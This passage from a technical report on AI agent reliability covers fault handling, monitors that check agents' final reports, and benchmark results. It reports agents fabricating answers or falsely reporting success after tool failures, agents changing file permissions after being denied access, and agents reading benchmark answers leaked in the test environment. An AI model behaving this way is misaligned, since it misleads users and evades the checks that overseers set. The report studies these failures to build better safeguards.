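4. If a result comes back, the software tests it against the tool's outcome contracts.
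5. The response depends on the outcome. The software repeats the call with the same key after a transient error and searches the hotel's records after an ambiguous one. It passes a fixable error to the model, which corrects the call. After an unrecoverable error or a suspicious result, the agent looks for another source it has permission to use, or stops.
6. One counter limits all attempts at the booking, whichever layer of software makes them.
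7. When the agent stops, it tells the user what happened, and the software checks this report against the log and the tool results.

An exchange-rate lookup needs no key or reviewer, but a second source is worth having.

The software has to write the log entry before it sends the request. If it waited until the hotel replied, a crash in between could leave the user with a booked room that the agent has no record of.

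### Checking the final report

An agent that has failed can do further harm by reporting success. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) measured how often this happens by running four agents on 30 tasks with nine kinds of fault, using real files, databases and a local web server. Across 2,100 runs, the agents gave the right answer in 45.6%, gave a wrong or unsupported one in 17.3%, and reported a problem or gave no result in the other 37.1%.

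The researchers then added a monitor that used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once an error appeared, the monitor reviewed every step and could send the agent an instruction. Before the agent submitted its answer, ordinary code checked whether any of the answer's main values appeared in a tool result. The code also recalculated totals, averages and counts from the rows the agent had retrieved. At this stage, the model checked only that the answer addressed the original question. If a check failed, the agent could revise its answer once.

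With the monitor, right answers rose to 56.3% and wrong or unsupported ones fell to 10.8%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the final check from that of the reviews during the run. Those reviews also add a lot of computation, averaging 6.4 extra model calls per run, compared with about 11 steps for the agent.

The monitor helped least when a tool returned only part of the data, cutting wrong or unsupported answers from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of these 324 runs it never acted, because no error had appeared. One agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Recalculating the total would have produced the same wrong figure, since $32,000 was the correct sum of the rows the agent received.

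A prompt that told agents to report missing data and never invent values lowered the overall rate of wrong or unsupported answers from 17.3% to 13.7%. With partial data, however, the rate rose from 38% to 40%. The instruction can't help an agent that hasn't noticed rows are missing.

### Which failures still get through

The table matches each type of failure to the part of the design that handles it:

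| Failure | Main safeguard | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool, wrong argument name or type | Tool list and schema | Little, if the schema is accurate |
| Valid but wrong argument, unsuitable tool | Preconditions, second model | Errors the reviewer misses, details the user never gave |
| Call made too early | Preconditions | Steps for which nobody wrote a rule |
| Brief outage | Retry with growing waits | Outages that outlast the limit |
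| Refused access | Error classification, truthful report | Refusals that the software mistakes for brief outages |
| Lost reply after an action | Idempotency key, search of records | Duplicates at services that don't accept keys |
| Impossible value, missing field | Outcome contract | Faults that break no known rule |
| Plausible wrong number | Independent second source | Errors that both sources share |
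| Partial data | Comparison with a known total or row count | Most cases where no total is available |
| Plausible wrong text | Second source, human review | Most cases |
| Wrong reasoning in code that runs | Tests with known answers | Most cases in new, one-off programs |
| False report of success | Check against the log and tool results | Reports based on results that were already wrong |

One of the largest gaps is in detecting text that is plausible but wrong. Outcome Monitors caught only 22% of such faults. If a hotel's page wrongly lists cancellation as free, the agent needs another source that gives the real policy.

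Wrong reasoning can pass every check in the design if the code runs. When the hotel agent forgets the second night, the program runs, the price is positive and the final report matches the tool's result. A developer who foresees this mistake can write a rule against it, but nobody can foresee the mistakes in every program an agent might write.

### How the safeguards interfere with one another

Every check sometimes rejects a correct call or result, and these false alarms add up over a long task. Outcome Monitors flagged 1.39% of correct results in one test. If false alarms were independent, about 24% of 20-call tasks would contain at least one. By comparison, if 0.5% of calls failed implicitly, only about 10% of 20-call tasks would contain an implicit failure.

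A mistaken warning can derail a run that was going well, and in fault-free tests the monitor harmed as many runs as it helped. Panthi and Abdelfattah calculate how common faults must be for the monitor's warnings to be worthwhile. By their central estimates, the warnings do no net harm at any fault rate. At the unfavorable ends of their uncertainty ranges, the warnings help only if at least about a third of tasks contain a fault.

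The more power a checker has, the more harm its mistakes do. An early version of Kaynar and colleagues' monitor used a model to judge whether the final answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. The finished version still lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's share of correct answers by 5.7 percentage points, while lowering its share of wrong or unsupported answers by 6.9 points.

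Monitors that examine whole runs have a similar problem. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that many of these monitors' alarms are false when failures are rare. They recommend using the monitors to decide which runs a person should review first.

Classification errors also affect later steps. If the software misclassifies a permanent refusal as a brief outage, it prompts the model to try again. The useless retries may use up the shared limit before the agent tries another source.

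Retries multiply when several layers of software each retry a failed call. Suppose the hotel's client library, the agent framework and the model each allow three retries after the first attempt. One booking could then produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests. If the hotel's server is overloaded, the extra traffic could prolong the outage. It is safer for only one layer to retry and for the others to pass errors on immediately.

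Removing old errors from the model's context can also make retries unsafe, unless the log in step 2 still records any booking that might have gone through.

### How many faults remain

A rough calculation shows what such a design might achieve. All the inputs are assumptions:

| | Explicit failures | Implicit failures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all calls | 2% | 0.5% |
| Detected | 100% | 46% |
| Recovered, once detected | 80% | 30% |
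| Unrecovered, as a share of all calls | 0.40% | 0.43% |

The two failure rates are invented for the example. The 80% is close to ToolMaze's average for explicit transient faults when the prompt included a warning, so it is optimistic for permanent ones. The 46% is the detection rate of Outcome Monitors on faults written by someone who hadn't seen its contracts. The 30% is based on the same system, which rescued 22% to 35% of failing runs in seven of eight comparisons. Those failing runs may include some in which it missed the fault, so recovery after detection could be somewhat higher.

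The last row comes from these sums:

explicit: 2% × (1 − 0.80) = 0.40%

implicit: 0.5% × (1 − 0.46 × 0.30) ≈ 0.43%

Implicit failures start out four times rarer, yet slightly more of them remain. Together, about 0.83% of calls end in an unrecovered fault. If faults are independent, the share of 20-call tasks with at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0083)²⁰ ≈ 15%

Recovery lowers the figure from about 40% to 15.4%, and nearly all of that improvement comes from handling explicit failures. If the agent recovered from no implicit failures, the figure would rise only to 16.5%.

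Detection is more useful if the agent stops whenever it can't recover. Only the undetected 54% of implicit failures would then stay hidden, or 0.27% of all calls. About 5% of 20-call tasks would contain a hidden fault, and the user would know about the other failures. This assumes the agent always stops when it should, which current agents often fail to do.

### Designing a fair test

Testing a detector only on naturally occurring faults would take far too long. A developer would need roughly 15,000 runs with the detector and as many without it to show reliably that it had lowered the share of faulty tasks from 16.5% to 15.4%. Fault injection makes failures common, so the test needs fewer runs.

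Both versions of a system should face the same faults. Tian and colleagues use the task, the tool, the position of the call and a fixed seed to determine where each fault occurs, so runs with and without hints follow the same fault schedule. The test software also has to record whether each fault took effect. In Kaynar and colleagues' test, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault in 118 of the 2,100 runs. In another 84, the software tried to shorten a result but couldn't. Counting such runs as recoveries would overstate how often the agent recovers from faults.

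The test also needs clean controls, runs of the same tasks without faults, to measure how often the safeguards block a correct call, delay the task or turn a right answer into a wrong one. A developer can then weigh that harm against the safeguards' benefit at the fault rate expected in real use.

Tests should judge success by what the agent did rather than by what it reported. For a booking, a program can check the hotel's database for the right guest, dates and room. But the final state doesn't reveal every duplicate action. If an agent updates a support ticket twice with the same text, the ticket looks the same as after one update, even though the customer may have received two notifications. The service therefore needs its own record of every action.

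Tests should also check values from the middle of a run, because an agent can use a wrong value and still pass a check of the final result. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of methods, recommends measuring the whole trajectory because an agent's reliability depends on how it acts throughout a task.

Grading is more dependable when the right answers are known. Kaynar and colleagues asked two language models to sort 216 runs by type of behavior, such as looping or drifting from the task, and the models agreed on 67%. The same models agreed on 94% when they compared the final answers with the right ones.

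The researchers also have to decide what counts as a correct response when an agent is denied access to a service or file. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' experiments, agents could change a file's permissions after being denied access, and DeepSeek-V4's share of right answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Changing the permissions is an effective repair in a test, but if the files stood for a company's real ones, a good benchmark would count it as a failure unless the agent was authorized to make the change.

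### Succeeding every time

Running each task once can't show whether an agent is dependable. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of all runs. It may have a 90% chance on every task, or it may always solve nine tasks out of ten and never solve the tenth. A user could learn to avoid the tenth task, but can't avoid failures that could happen on any task.

Repeated runs tell these agents apart. The measure pass^k is the probability that all *k* runs of a task succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then:

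pass^k = pᵏ

If a task counts as solved only when all five runs succeed, an agent with a 90% chance of solving each task on each run scores about 59%, while an agent that always solves the same nine out of ten tasks scores 90%.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines this measure with two kinds of stress, reworded requests and injected faults. Its score is R(k, ε, λ), where *k* is the number of runs, ε is how heavily the software rewords the request, and λ is the intensity of the faults. The rewordings include synonyms, irrelevant details and corrections partway through a request. The benchmark covers scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. A program checks the final state, such as whether the right passenger has a confirmed flight.

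Gupta ran 1,280 episodes on 20 tasks, with two runs per setting. The study tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old, in two agent designs, ReAct, which alternates reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion, which also has the model reflect on its failures. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, rewording the requests lowered success from 96.9% to 88.1%, and rewording them and introducing faults lowered it to 84.0%. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%).

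In a separate test, each run had one type of fault or a mixture:

| Fault | Success |
|---|---|
| Timeouts | 98.75% |
| Partial responses | 97.50% |
| Mixture | 96.25% |
| Rate limits | 93.75% |

Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm. But each figure comes from only 80 runs, and the best and worst results differ by four runs, so the order could be due to chance. The mixture of faults can include out-of-date data, which may look completely normal, but Gupta didn't test that fault alone.

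The paper also says that single-run scores overestimate reliability by 20% to 40%, but its tables don't support this. The largest gap by subject is in travel and online shopping, where ReAct succeeded in 87.5% of single runs and in both runs for 75.0% of tasks. More runs per task would probably widen the gap.

### Princeton's reliability tracker

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* compares 15 agents on τ-bench and GAIA, a set of research questions that require tools. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), who describe the method in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, run each task five times and group 12 measures under consistency, predictability, robustness and safety. Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The overall score averages the first three groups and leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

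These are the tracker's current figures for four of the agents:

| Agent | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Fault robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most reliable | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Least reliable | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The figures average the two benchmarks, and a model's scores on them can differ a lot. GPT-5.5's reliability is 0.79 on one and 0.89 on the other, according to Princeton's page on the model. The newest model in the tracker dates from May 2026, so the table leaves out the strongest current models.

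Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy have brought only small gains in reliability. That depends partly on how they define reliability. For a task that an agent solves in a share *p* of its runs, outcome consistency is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

Outcome consistency is 1 for an agent that always succeeds and also for one that always fails. This is why the least reliable agent, which gets 16.7% of tasks right, has a higher outcome consistency than GPT-5.5. The measure is useful for predicting what an agent will do, but pass^k is a better measure for a user who needs the task done.

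Fault robustness is accuracy with injected faults divided by accuracy without them, with a maximum of 1. Twelve of the 15 agents score 0.95 or more. Faults caused most runs to fail in ToolMaze, but the tracker's faults are much milder. About 90% of them are timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network failures, and none is a plausible wrong value.

The test software also hides most of them from the agent. In the published pseudocode, 20% of calls develop a fault, but the software then makes up to three recovery attempts of its own, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of calls in which the agent sees a fault is therefore:

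0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

High scores on this measure show that agents cope with occasional explicit errors. They reveal nothing about wrong exchange rates.

The tracker's history shows how easily a test can go wrong. Its maintainers found that agents could get GAIA's correct answers from a file in the test environment and from copies on the web, and they blocked access to both. They also use only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier review found errors in the other 24.

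### Testing the parts together

A search found no study that tests all seven steps together, although one may exist. The closest is *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), which combines authorization checks, a log of actions, idempotency keys, a search of the target system after a crash, and tamper-evident records. Xu recorded 96 model responses to 24 cases and replayed them with ten kinds of fault. Windows and Linux had 7,513 trials each, and their results were nearly identical apart from speed.

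After crashes and repeated deliveries, the complete system duplicated none of 200 actions, while each of three simpler versions duplicated 117. With only the search after a crash removed, the system still made no duplicates, but in all 100 cases it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. With only the log and the functions that depend on it removed, the system recovered in 200 of 300 cases instead of all 300.

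Because of its protections, the complete system handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. It also did not mark an action as complete until it had saved the evidence. When Xu made the saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved, including some that had gone through exactly once.

Xu replayed recorded responses, so no model had to notice a wrong result, correct a call or write a truthful report. Kaynar and colleagues tested live models on those tasks but didn't test whether agents duplicated actions after a lost reply.

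A combined test would give live agents both sets of faults and compare the complete design with seven versions that each lack one step. With 100 tasks, ten kinds of fault plus a clean control, and five runs of each, the test would take 44,000 runs. Measuring how each pair of steps interferes would require versions that lack two steps, which adds 21 versions and 115,500 runs.
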